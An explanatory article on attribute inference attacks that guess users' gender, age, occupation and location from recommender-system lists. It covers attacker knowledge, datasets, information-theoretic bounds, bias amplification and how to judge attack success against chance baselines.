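# Inferring users' gender, age, occupation and location from their recommendation lists

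## Recommendation lists, and who can see them

A recommender system is software that picks the few items in a large catalogue that a particular person is most likely to want. Shops, news sites, music players and film services all use them. Suppose a film service recommends *Die Hard*, *Speed*, *The Rock*, *Under Siege* and *Top Gun* to a customer. A stranger who saw only this list would probably guess that the customer is a man. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Hayder, 2026) introduces the problem with nearly the same example, saying that if a system recommends only action films to a user, the user is likely male.

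A stranger who guesses someone's gender from their recommendation list relies on shared beliefs about who watches what. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, surveyed 630 people about such beliefs, hypothesizing that romance, drama and family films are associated with women, and horror, action, crime and war films with men. These beliefs are crude, since many women love action films, but a program doesn't need them. Given the lists and genders of a few thousand people, it can count which films appear more often in men's lists and which in women's. It can do the same for age, occupation and location, where a stranger would hardly know what to guess.

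The five suggestions are a recommendation list, or top-N list, which consists of the N items that a recommender ranks highest for a user and shows to them. The list is based on the user's history, the record of what they rated, bought, watched or played. Most people would consider the history private but would not worry about the list. Companies seem to see it the same way. Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, observe that services strictly limit access to histories, while the much larger record of what the system showed to people gets less attention and circulates more widely.

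### How a recommender makes a list

A recommender starts with a table that has one row for each user and one column for each item. Each cell records what the user did with the item, such as a rating from 1 to 5, or a 1 for a song played. Most cells are empty. MovieLens 100K, a public collection of film ratings that much of this research relies on, contains 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people, which fill about 6 per cent of the table. The recommender has to estimate the missing values.

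Collaborative filtering bases the estimate on other users' behaviour. If most people who liked *Die Hard* and *Speed* also liked *The Rock*, the system will suggest *The Rock* to somebody who has rated only the first two. The method needs no description of the films, not even their genre. A fan of action films will still get a list full of action films, because users with similar ratings watched them.

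The usual way to do this is matrix factorisation, which *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013) describes as a building block of most recommender systems. It gives each user and each item a vector of numbers, called an embedding. To score an item for a user, the system multiplies their two vectors number by number and adds up the results (the dot product). For example, if a user's vector is (0.9, 0.2), that of *The Rock* is (0.8, 0.1) and that of *Sense and Sensibility* is (0.1, 0.9), then *The Rock* scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and *Sense and Sensibility* scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27. Real embeddings are longer. *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2019) used 70 numbers for each user and each film.

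Nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. They start out random, and training adjusts them. One common procedure, Bayesian personalised ranking, draws a user *u*, an item *i* that the user has rated and an item *j* that the user has not, and then changes the vectors so as to lower the quantity

−ln σ(s(u,i) − s(u,j)),

where s is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the rated item scores well above the unrated one. After many such draws, users with similar histories tend to have similar vectors, and so do items that attract the same people. Newer systems often replace the dot product with a neural network, or build a user's vector out of the vectors of the items that the user has rated, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*,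 do. The principle stays the same: people and items get positions in one space, and closeness in that space counts as interest.

Making the list is then simple. In the system that Beigi and colleagues built, the program scores every film that the user has not rated, sorts the films by score and keeps the top N. Researchers choose N to suit themselves: Hayder tested lists of 5 and 10 films, others lists of up to 50. The cut matters for an attacker in two ways. It throws away the scores, so that only the items and their order remain. And since it passes over everything the user has already rated, somebody who holds such a list does not hold a single entry of the history. Whatever the list gives away about the user, it gives away indirectly. (Commercial lists are messier. As Xin and colleagues point out, services also mix in advertisements and other items for reasons of their own.)

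This procedure doesn't require the user's gender or age. Some services still collect them at registration and use them as input, mostly to help with new customers who have little history. A system that takes users' attributes as input along with their histories is an attribute-trained recommender.

### What an attacker may hold

An attribute inference attack uses data about a user to predict a personal attribute that the user has not disclosed. Security papers often mix up attacks with similar names, so Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) devote much of their survey, *Inference Attacks*, to distinguishing them. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. A property inference attack, as Wu, Cui and colleagues use the term, concerns the training data as a whole, for instance its ratio of men to women. Model inversion tries to reconstruct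 training data, such as a face. Xin and colleagues tried to infer a person's past clicks, rather than a demographic attribute, from the items on that person's screen.

The word "attack" is conventional in this field and doesn't necessarily imply malice. Zhang and Liu (2026) call the attacker an "analyst" in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*.

A list-only attack is an attribute inference attack in which the attacker's only data about the target is the recommendation list. The attacker may still know a great deal about other people. Anything the attacker has besides the target's list is extra knowledge. This extra knowledge varies greatly between published attacks, and a success rate means little without a description of it.

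An attacker who has only the list must rely on general knowledge of the world, as the stranger did with the action films. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used a large language model as the attacker. They gave it the advertisements that Facebook had shown to each user, but no examples of other users to learn from. Advertisers' choices of audience also shape an advertising stream, so it is not quite a top-N list, but the attacker is in the same position.

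Most attackers in the literature also have labelled users, whose data and attributes they know and use to train a classifier. *RAID* (2025) describes this as the standard pattern across recommenders, social media and mobile apps: the attacker collects data from people who disclosed the attribute, trains a classifier on it, and applies the classifier to those who did not. Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, were to their knowledge the first to try this with recommendation lists alone. They trained their classifier on the lists and attributes of four fifths of the users, then predicted the attributes of the remaining fifth. The weakest of Zhang and Liu's four attackers, a "curious" user of the recommender, also has labelled users, and they vary the share of people who disclose an attribute from 10 to 90 per cent. Hayder's attack takes only the target's recommended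 films as input, but its model was also trained on labelled users, since the other 90 per cent of users in the training data still had their attributes.

Labelled lists are a substantial requirement, because an outsider needs hundreds or thousands of them from the same recommender, each with its owner's true gender or age, before targeting anyone.

Descriptions of the items are far easier to obtain, because titles and plot summaries are public. Another of Zhang and Liu's attackers turns each title into a vector with BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. The attacker can then treat two films as similar even if no labelled user was ever recommended one of them. (For Chen and colleagues' language model, an advertisement's own picture and text serve as its description.) Zhang and Liu's best-equipped attacker also has the histories of other users, and can use them to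 build a substitute recommender, a model that imitates the real one, whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

An attacker who has the target's own ratings as well as the recommendation list may hardly need the list, since Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012), in *BlurMe*, inferred gender from a user's ratings without one. Yet the attacker has both in two of the best-known papers on the subject. Beigi and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, gave their test classifier a single vector with one position for each film in the catalogue, filled in for the films the user had rated and those the system had recommended. A correct guess from such a vector does not show that the list contributed anything. Slokom and colleagues also mention an older attack, by Calandrino and colleagues in 2011, that combined a recommender's output with a few transactions the attacker already knew about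 to recover further transactions, not attributes.

Normally only an insider can read the model's embeddings. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training* argues that the vector representing a user may itself reveal private information. Zhang and Liu include an attacker who develops the recommender and has access to the item embeddings. Beigi and colleagues, whom Slokom and colleagues also put in this group, belong there only in part. They trained their recommender against a built-in adversary that reads user and item embeddings, but they measured the leak with a separate adversary that sees only which films are in the history and on the list. According to Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, companies frequently share user and item embeddings with third-party service providers, so access is not always limited to insiders.

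The company that runs the recommender has all of this data, and it can also choose what to ask users. *Recommending with an Agenda* treats the recommender as the attacker. It asks a new user to rate a few items, as many services do, and chooses items whose ratings will quickly reveal a private attribute.

### Who sees a list besides its owner

The 2024 survey *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* includes recommendation lists among the data an attribute inference attack can start from. There is public evidence for some of the ways an attacker could get these lists, but others are mainly just mentioned in the introductions of papers.

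People who share an account, a tablet or a living-room television often see each other's lists. This claim rests on everyday experience, and the attack papers do not measure it. Such sharing may also matter less than it seems for gender and age, because people who live together usually know both already.

Screenshots and shared feeds would let strangers see recommendation lists. Zhang and Liu call lists easily accessible and say they can be obtained through sharing on social media, comments in forums, and recommendations from bloggers and websites, but they offer no data on how often people post their lists. The last example is doubtful because a blogger's recommendations depend on the blogger's taste, not on any user's history. Zhang and colleagues point to group recommendation and to services that let friends follow each other's activity, such as Spotify. But a friend's activity on Spotify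 is what the friend is playing, which is history, not a recommendation list. It remains an assumption that strangers can get personalised lists in these ways. The assumption is reasonable for a single list but much weaker for the thousands of labelled lists that a classifier needs.

The evidence is stronger for browser add-ons. An add-on with permission to read web pages can copy whatever the page displays, and researchers have done this with users' consent. For *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022), one team published a Chrome extension that extracts every advertisement from a user's Facebook timeline, and recruited people through Prolific, a marketplace for study participants, to keep it running for at least six weeks. It collected 102,000 different advertisements from 40,000 advertisers. Chen and colleagues worked with a similar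 collection, which Australian volunteers had donated through a browser plugin. Some research groups therefore already hold donated feeds together with facts about the donors. Chen and colleagues assume a hostile version of this method, in which a coupon finder or an ad blocker gathers the same material without telling anyone.

The best-documented way for outsiders to see recommendation lists is through a released log. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) released six weeks of records from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, covering 1,103,602 users and almost 38 million page views from the spring of 2023. Each record lists the articles in view during a visit, in shuffled order, and which ones the reader clicked. Random codes replace the readers' identities, but some account holders had given the newspaper their gender, age and postcode. *RecSys Challenge 2024* (2024) describes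 a public competition that used the data, in which contestants were allowed to use gender and age. Outsiders therefore received records of what a site had shown to people, along with the attributes of some of them.

*EB-NeRD* is an imperfect example for two reasons. Its log does not mark which articles a recommender picked for the reader and which appeared on the page for everyone. It also contains readers' clicks, so anyone who holds the log also has their history. Similar logs exist for MIND, a news collection from Microsoft, and for the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, and Xin and colleagues ran their attack on both. They also suggest that departments within a company may share such logs to work together, which is plausible, but they do not document a case.

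### The datasets

Nearly all the experiments on film and music lists use a few old public collections, which contain users' histories rather than recommendation lists. The researchers train their own recommender on these histories, use it to produce a list for each user, and attack those lists. The lists attacked in the MovieLens experiments were therefore never shown to MovieLens users.

MovieLens 100K comes from a film-rating website run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. Its 943 users each rated at least 20 films from 1 to 5 in 1997 and 1998, and stated their gender, age, occupation (one of 21) and American postcode. Studies differ in how many users they keep and how they group them. For example, Slokom and colleagues kept 845 users and sorted them into seven age groups, while Beigi and colleagues kept all 943 and used three age groups.

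MovieLens 1M is a larger dataset with the same attributes. It has 1,000,209 ratings of somewhat under 4,000 films from 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000. Zhang and Liu's overview of their data swaps the numbers of users and films. Slokom and colleagues used 5,755 of the users and mapped their postcodes to 52 states and territories.

The LastFM data record what people played on the music service Last.fm. Slokom and colleagues used data on 836 users and about 12,000 artists, including each user's gender and country. Zhang and Liu used 844 users from the LastFM-1k collection, whose listening records end in 2009. They counted songs instead of artists, which gave them 71,699 items, and had only gender to predict.

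Yahoo Movies contains ratings from roughly 7,000 users of Yahoo's film site in the early 2000s, along with their gender and year of birth. Hayder converted it into about 200,000 linked facts of the form "this user, rated, this film". Roy and colleagues also used it, but for an attack on ratings.

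## How a list comes to carry demographic information

A recommender can give men and women different lists without collecting users' gender. Men and women on average choose different films, so the attribute A (here gender) is associated with differences in the history H, and the recommender computes the list L from that history. In the chain A → H → L, the first arrow stands for a statistical association, which may have any number of causes, and the second stands for the recommender's computation.

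How much demographic information a user's choices carry depends on the items. *Crank up the volume* (Lin, Mobasher and colleagues, 2019) studied 981 men and 278 women from MovieLens 1M who had rated many action and romance films. Action films made up 72 per cent of the men's choices between these two genres and 50 per cent of the women's. Choices between crime and science fiction barely differed, with science fiction making up 70 per cent of the men's and 67 per cent of the women's. A preference for romance over action is therefore a clue to a user's gender, but a preference for crime over science fiction is nearly useless for inferring it. Musical taste is similarly linked to location. *Global and country-specific mainstreaminess measures* (2019) analysed about 800 million listening events from some 53,000 Last.fm users in 47 countries, and found substantial differences between countries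 in which popular artists people play.

Collaborative filtering carries such differences over into the list. It also uses other people's histories, but these are the same whoever the list is for, so they can't explain why one person's list differs from another's.

### Three films and the odds

Suppose that 28 per cent of a service's users are women, as in MovieLens 1M. Before seeing a list, an attacker should put the odds that a user is a woman at 0.28 to 0.72, or 0.39. The attacker then sees three films on the user's list. A woman is 3 times as likely as a man to get the first film, 2 times as likely to get the second and 1.5 times as likely to get the third. Under Bayes' rule, the attacker multiplies the odds by these ratios:

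0.39 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.5

Odds of 3.5 are a probability of 3.5 / 4.5, or 78 per cent, so the three films have changed the more likely gender from male to female. A film is evidence that a user is a woman if it is recommended to a larger share of women than of men, even if most of the people who get it are men. Men are so numerous on this service that they make up 56 per cent of the people who get the second film and 63 per cent of those who get the third.

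For almost any real list, though, 78 per cent is too high. Multiplying the ratios is only right if, among women, getting one of the films makes the others no more likely, and the same holds among men. Naive Bayes classifiers assume this, and they are known for overconfident estimates. Recommenders break the assumption because they pick every item on a list with the same user vector.

In the extreme case, a recommender responds to a single taste. If 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men are romance fans, and the recommender shows the first film only to fans and the other two mostly to fans, the films can have exactly the ratios 3, 2 and 1.5. But a user who is shown the first film must be a fan, so the other two add no information about gender. The odds that the user is a woman stay at 0.39 × 3 = 1.17, a probability of 54 per cent, even if the list contains ten more romance films. Real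 recommenders respond to many tastes at once, so in an example like this one, a real list will usually give a probability between 54 and 78 per cent.

*Recommending with an Agenda* builds a correction for this into its classifier, although for ratings rather than lists. The model behind it treats a rating as the sum of three things: the match between the user's vector and the film's, a shift that depends on the film and the user's gender, and noise. The classifier doesn't know the user's vector, so it averages over all the vectors the user might have. It then guesses one gender or the other depending on the sign of

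δᵀ M r̄ + log(π₊ / π₋).

Here r̄ contains the user's ratings, each measured from the midpoint between the two genders' shifts for that film, and δ contains half the difference between those shifts. The last term is the logarithm of the prior odds, the 0.39 of the example (up to a scaling of the first term). Without the matrix M, the formula would add up the evidence film by film, which on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying the ratios. M discounts any pattern in the ratings that an ordinary taste could explain, so ten high ratings for similar romances count for much less than ten times as much as one. The logistic regression that Slokom and colleagues used on lists can learn something similar, because it fits the weights of all the items together, but it needs enough labelled lists to do so.

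### A ceiling on the leak

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, averaged over the possible values of X. It is measured in bits and is zero when X is useless for guessing Y. If 28 per cent of users are women, the uncertainty about one user's gender is 0.86 bits, so a recommendation list can carry at most 0.86 bits of information about gender.

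The history sets a lower limit still. If the recommender does not get A as an input, then

I(A;L) ≤ I(A;H).

This is the data processing inequality, and the proof is short. Consider how much H and L together reveal about A. One can count the history first and then whatever the list adds, or the list first and then whatever the history adds. The total has to be the same:

I(A;H) + I(A;L | H) = I(A;L) + I(A;H | L),

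where the bar means "for someone who already knows". The recommender made the list out of the history, so to someone who already knows the history the list adds nothing about gender, and I(A;L | H) is zero. The term I(A;H | L) can't be negative. So I(A;L) can't be larger than I(A;H). Adding random noise to the list doesn't change the argument, as long as the noise has nothing to do with gender.

By the data processing inequality, a list can't hold more information about a person's gender than the full history does. *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical attacker who glances at the recommendations on a stranger's screen and immediately infers demographic and financial facts about the person. The inequality allows this, but whatever the attacker learns from the list was already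 in the history. Resheff and colleagues apply the same inequality inside the recommender. It computes its predictions from the user's vector, so the vector holds at least as much information about gender as the predictions do. Each stage between the history and the finished list can lose information about gender but can't add any.

It also follows that an ideal attacker who knows the full history learns nothing new from the list, which is what I(A;L | H) = 0 means. If a classifier that already has someone's complete ratings improves when it also gets their list, the improvement must come from how the classifier learns, not from more information about that person.

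The bound no longer applies when the recommender has the target's own attribute, because A then reaches L without passing through H. For example, a service might give new customers a starting list based on the gender they registered. Their histories are empty, but the list fully reveals their gender. Slokom and colleagues found that giving a recommender user attributes can strengthen the signal in its lists. But if the recommender only learned from other people's genders and the target left the field blank, the target's list still depends only on the target's history, and the bound holds for that person.

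A recommendation list can reflect a user's location even if the user never entered it. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) used data from the streaming service Deezer, which include a country for each user based on their IP address. They trained some recommenders separately on each country's listeners, which they call a realistic set-up for a global service. The model then depends on the user's country, so two people with identical histories in France and Brazil can get different lists. Advertising feeds can also carry demographic information that a user's history does not, because advertisers can pick their audience by age or gender.

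The inequality sets an upper bound on how much a list can reveal about gender but no lower bound, so a list may reveal nothing. Resheff and colleagues also prove a condition under which the predictions must carry some information about the attribute. The condition is that the predictions reveal more about what the user really likes than the amount that remains uncertain to someone who knows the attribute. If such predictions carried no information about the attribute, what the two separately reveal about the user's likes would add up to more than there is to know about them.

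The theorem is correct, but its condition is very hard to meet. Gender explains only a little of whether somebody likes a given film. If the uncertainty about that is 1 bit and gender accounts for 0.05 bits of it, the theorem covers only recommenders whose predictions supply more than 0.95 bits. For a yes-or-no question, that means being wrong less than 1% of the time, and no film recommender comes near that. Resheff and colleagues conclude that any meaningful recommender will leak any user characteristic, but this doesn't follow for recommenders of ordinary accuracy, so one has to measure whether their lists leak.

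### Why a list can still help a real attacker

The attacker in the inequality knows exactly how films correlate with gender, has the user's whole history and has unlimited computing power. Real attackers have limits that make a list more useful to them than the inequality implies.

An attacker may know only part of the history. Someone who has read a colleague's five public reviews knows five entries out of perhaps two hundred. The recommender used all two hundred, so the list can carry information about the other 195. The inequality compares the list with the complete history, so it doesn't limit how much the list can add to what this attacker already knows.

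Having few labelled users is a subtler handicap. Suppose the target's history consists of obscure films that none of the attacker's labelled users has seen. In principle the history may point clearly to a woman in her fifties, but the attacker has no way of knowing that. The recommender has learned from all users' histories which films go with these obscure ones, and it may well fill the target's list with better-known films that also occur in the labelled users' lists. The attacker may then be able to infer the target's gender and age from the list, though not from the history.

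*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise. It fixes a family V of prediction rules that an observer can use, and measures how much the best rule in the family improves when it gets X as input. This measure equals ordinary mutual information when V is unrestricted, but processing X can increase it when V is restricted. The paper's main example is an encrypted message, which in principle contains everything the plain text does. A reader without the key cannot use it, so decryption creates usable information where there was practically none. The paper also bounds the error in estimating usable information from a sample. For typical families, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many, and it is larger for more complicated families. An attacker with a few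 hundred labelled users therefore has to use fairly simple rules, which work best on data that somebody else has already condensed.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) objects that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable, much as embeddings are easier to learn from than raw word counts. The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality concerns mutual information, which is a different quantity from usable information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops the idea further by distinguishing between the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn and whatever looks random to that observer.

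Roy and colleagues added two numbers to each user's film ratings: how much the user had watched in stereotypically male genres, and how much in stereotypically female ones. Anyone with the ratings and a public list of genres can work these numbers out, so they contain no new facts about the user. Their classifiers still inferred gender better with the numbers than from the ratings alone. Recommendation lists could well help in the same way, although Roy and colleagues did not test any.

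### Recommenders that widen or narrow the gap

A recommender can exaggerate the differences between groups or smooth them out. Researchers who study fairness have measured this under the name of bias disparity, which Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, define as follows. Take the share of a group's choices that fall in some category, for example the share of women's choices that are romance films. Divide it by the category's share of the catalogue, and call the result the group's bias. Do the same for the films that the recommender shows to the group. Bias disparity is the relative change from one to the other:

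(bias in the recommendations − bias in the histories) / bias in the histories.

Tsintzou and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 simulated users in two equal groups, each preferring a different half of the catalogue. Their nearest-neighbour recommender found the users most similar to the target and suggested the ten items those users had chosen most often. When 60 per cent or less of each group's choices came from its preferred half, the recommendations showed the same preference or a weaker one. Above 60 per cent, the preference in the recommendations grew sharply, and at 80 per cent each group was recommended only items from its preferred half. Much of this effect comes from cutting the list to ten, since the preference was much milder among all the items the neighbours had chosen. The recommender ranks items by how many neighbours chose them, so items with only a modest lead can fill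 the whole list.

For the 1,259 real MovieLens users in the action and romance sample, the same method shifted both men's and women's recommendations towards action. The men's bias for romance fell from 0.58 to 0.28 and the women's from 1.03 to 0.85. Romance still became a better clue to gender, because an attacker compares the groups and the men's bias fell proportionally more. A romance film was 1.8 times as typical of women as of men in the histories (1.03 / 0.58) and 3.0 times as typical in the recommendations (0.85 / 0.28).

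This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which says only that the whole list can't contain more information about the user than the whole history. A single entry in the list can easily reveal more than a single entry in the history, because each recommended film draws on dozens of ratings. Averages like these also don't show how often an attack would succeed. The average amount of romance in women's lists would be the same if every list had a moderate amount or if some were full of it and the rest had none.

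The choice of algorithm strongly affects how much men's and women's lists differ. Lin and colleagues compared eight algorithms on the same kind of sample. Two nearest-neighbour methods pushed both men and women towards action films, but the one that compares users moved the men more, which widened the gap between the groups, while the one that compares items moved the women more, which narrowed it. Two forms of matrix factorisation, BiasedMF and SVD++, pulled both groups towards an even split between action and romance. A third, WRMF, gave men slightly more action and women slightly less.

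BiasedMF and SVD++, which appear to protect privacy better, were by far the worst recommenders in the comparison. They scored 0.20 and 0.17 on nDCG, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the top of a list matches what users chose. Showing everyone the most popular films scored 0.48, and the best method scored 0.62. A recommender whose lists reflect little of what people like will also lose much of the difference between men and women, but few people would want to use it.

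### The pull of popular items

Most recommenders favour items that are already popular, which tends to weaken the demographic signal. In the extreme case, everyone gets the same list, and it carries no information about any user. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018), which studied the gender of authors rather than readers, checked for this by measuring the percentage of all recommendations that were distinct items. It found that one algorithm did not personalise at all on one of the datasets.

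Even a plain bestseller list can reveal a little about a user if the service leaves out items they have already seen. Someone who knows the bestsellers and sees that the third one is missing can infer that the user has watched it.

The pull grows when people follow the recommendations and the system then learns from what they chose. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) argues that this loop makes all users behave more alike, and each user more like their nearest neighbours. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated twenty rounds of the loop on MovieLens 1M. Under all three of their algorithms, the distance between men's and women's genre profiles shrank sharply, mostly because the women's profiles changed. Men had supplied three quarters of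 the ratings, so films that men had rated dominated the recommendations, and the women's profiles drifted towards the overall average. The loop thus weakens the link between gender and history, so each later list is built from histories that carry less information about gender.

Tsintzou and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop, for five rounds, and saw groups with strong preferences drift further apart. The two results are compatible because the invented groups were equal in size and had opposite tastes, whereas in MovieLens one group outnumbers the other and their tastes overlap. But in both simulations, users accepted films according to the recommender's ranking or scores. A simulated woman who gets an action film near the top of her list will probably take it, whatever she has liked before. Real people are pickier, so Mansoury and colleagues probably overstate how quickly men and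 women converge.

The closest we have to a measurement for location is the share of music from the listener's own country. In *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 rounds of recommendations for about 12,000 Last.fm users, each accepting one of ten recommended tracks per round. At the start, 18 per cent of the music they played was local. The table shows how much the local share of recommendations had changed by the end, along with each method's accuracy in the first round.

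| Method | Change in local share | Accuracy (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks | −47.5% | 0.03 |
| NeuMF | −39.7% | 0.08 |
| MultiVAE | −21.2% | 0.12 |
| BPR | −6.6% | 0.13 |
| LightGCN | −3.5% (not significant) | 0.14 |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% (not significant) | 0.26 |

The methods fall in the same order in both columns, with the more accurate ones better preserving the local share. Six methods on one dataset are limited evidence, but together with the weak results of BiasedMF and SVD++, they suggest that methods that recommend well also tend to preserve group differences. Averages can mislead here too. ItemKNN kept the average local share intact and kept the balance of popular and obscure tracks closer to the original than any other method did, yet among the personalised methods it changed individual users' mix of local, American and other music the most. A popularity measure therefore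 can't replace a measure of how much a list reveals about location.

Another reason for caution is that the same algorithm can favour local music in one setting and disfavour it in another. Matrosova and colleagues repeated an earlier Last.fm study with 30,000 Deezer users, 10,000 each from France, Germany and Brazil. On Last.fm data, NeuMF had recommended less local music than people played. On Deezer data, with ten recommendations per user and the same source of country labels, it recommended more than they played. Training on one country at a time could also reverse the bias, as could changing the definition of an artist's country. For German listeners, NeuMF favoured local music when artists were classified by where they come from, but disfavoured it when they were classified by where they are active.

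Local music made up 2.5 times as large a share of listening among Brazilians on Deezer as among Brazilians on Last.fm. In all three countries, some Deezer users played only local music, which makes them easy for an attacker to locate. Last.fm attracts enthusiasts who like English-language rock, so experiments on its data may well understate how much an ordinary listener's list reveals about where they live.

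### Length and order

The data processing inequality also applies to the list itself. Cutting a list from ten items to five, or shuffling it, is a form of processing, so the resulting list can't hold more information about gender than the original. The inequality doesn't determine how much information is lost. Items on a list reveal much of the same information, so the fortieth will usually add less than the fourth. Length can also change the mix of items. In one of the settings that Matrosova and colleagues tried, NeuMF recommended too little local music in lists of up to 45 tracks and too much in lists of 50 or more.

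The order of the list also carries some information. Hayder found that shuffling slightly reduced the attack's overall success, and Zhang and Liu have their classifier learn a separate weight for each position. Zhang and Liu also lengthen the target's list by adding similar items that they choose themselves. These additions can't contain anything new about the target, because Zhang and Liu derive them from the original list and from data about items and other people. If the additions help, they do so by making what the list already contained easier for a classifier to use.

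## What counts as doing better than guessing

On a service where most users are men, an attacker can get most users' gender right without seeing any recommendation lists, by guessing "male" for everyone. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that the lists leak personal information. An attack is evidence of a leak only if it scores higher than this kind of guessing, and whether it does can depend on the measure used.

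### Guessing without looking

Suppose again that 28 per cent of a service's users are women, this time 280 women and 720 men. An attacker using the constant guess labels every user with the most common value, which here is "man". An attacker using the proportional guess labels a random 72 per cent of users as men and the rest as women. A third attacker tosses a fair coin for each user.

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. The constant guess has an accuracy of 0.72 and the coin has 0.50. The proportional guess is right when it labels a man as a man (0.72 × 0.72) or a woman as a woman (0.28 × 0.28), which adds up to 0.60. Nobody can beat the constant guess on accuracy without information about the individual users, because calling a random user a woman is right only 28 per cent of the time.

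Accuracy does not show that the constant guess never identifies a woman. The F1 score is calculated for one class at a time, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either of them is low. For women, precision is the share of people called women who are women, and recall is the share of women whom the attacker calls women. The constant guess has a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 1 on men, so its F1 is 0.84 on men, but its F1 on women is 0. A study that reported F1 only for men would report 0.84 for an attacker who knows nothing about anyone. Even on women, the smaller class, calling everyone a woman gives an F1 of 0.44.

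Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, with equal weight for each. For the constant guess it is (0.84 + 0) / 2 = 0.42. In general, if the largest class has share p, the constant guess has precision p and recall 1 on that class, and so an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). Every other class gets 0. With two classes the average is p / (1 + p), and with k classes it is

2p / (k(1 + p)).

Since p is at most 1, 2p is at most 1 + p, so the constant guess has a macro-F1 of at most 1/k.

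The proportional guess does better. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying moral values in text, derives its score. If a share r of N users belongs to a class, the attacker assigns rN users to it at random and, on average, r²N of those assignments are correct. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all r. For gender, F1 is 0.72 for men and 0.28 for women, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.50. The fair coin gets 0.59 for men and 0.36 for women, a macro-F1 of about 0.47. With k classes, the proportional guess always has a macro-F1 of 1/k, because the shares add up to 1. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that no method of random guessing has a higher expected macro-F1, and that only guesses that match the class frequencies reach 1/k.

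An attack therefore has to beat the constant guess on accuracy and the proportional guess on macro-F1. An attack with a macro-F1 of 0.46 would beat the constant guess by four points and still do worse than a coin flip. Slokom and colleagues compared their classifier only with the constant guess, which is a weak test for macro-F1.

### A real leak that loses on accuracy

Suppose an attacker looks at the lists and splits the 1,000 users in half by how many romance films their lists contain. The half with more romance films has 225 women and 275 men, and the other half has 55 women and 445 men. The attacker guesses that everyone in the first half is a woman and everyone in the second half is a man.

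| Method | Accuracy | F1 on men | F1 on women | Macro-F1 | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Proportional guess | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Attack with lists | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

These lists leak information about gender, since women are four times as common in the first half as in the second. The attack finds 80 per cent of the women and beats every guess on macro-F1, but it is less accurate than the constant guess. Men are a majority even in the first half, so an attacker who wants the highest accuracy should label everybody a man, whatever the lists reveal.

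An accuracy no better than the largest class's share therefore doesn't prove that nothing leaks. Resheff and colleagues set that share as the target for their defence, and report that the defence reduced the accuracy of predicting gender and age from user vectors to that level. This shows that their classifiers no longer gained accuracy from the vectors, but the vectors could still have held information of the kind in the example. Zhang and Liu report only accuracy, and their results tables have no row for always guessing the largest class, so readers have to make that comparison themselves.

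The last column of the table, macro recall, is the average of the recall on each class. Opitz points out that with k classes, every chance guess gets exactly 1/k, however uneven the classes are. Macro recall is therefore the easiest of these measures to read, because there is only one number to beat.

### Different formulas under one name

*Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) compares two formulas that are both called "macro-F1". The one used here averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The second formula gives random guessing a higher score when the classes are uneven in size. In the example, it gives the fair coin 0.50 instead of 0.47.

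Another variant, weighted F1, weights each class's F1 by the share of users in that class. The constant guess gets 2p² / (1 + p), or 0.60 for gender. The proportional guess gets the sum of the squared shares, as *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) derives for its own baseline. That sum is also the proportional guess's accuracy, and for gender it is again 0.60. Opitz shows that correcting a wrong guess can lower weighted F1.

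The 1/k limit can reveal such mix-ups in published tables. With seven age groups, no chance guess should have a macro-F1 above 0.14, but Slokom and colleagues list 0.18 for the constant guess on MovieLens 1M in a table labelled macro-F1. That figure fits weighted F1 if the largest age group has 35 per cent of the users, which is about right for this dataset. Their gender baseline of 0.42 fits macro-F1, so the table's columns seem to use different measures.

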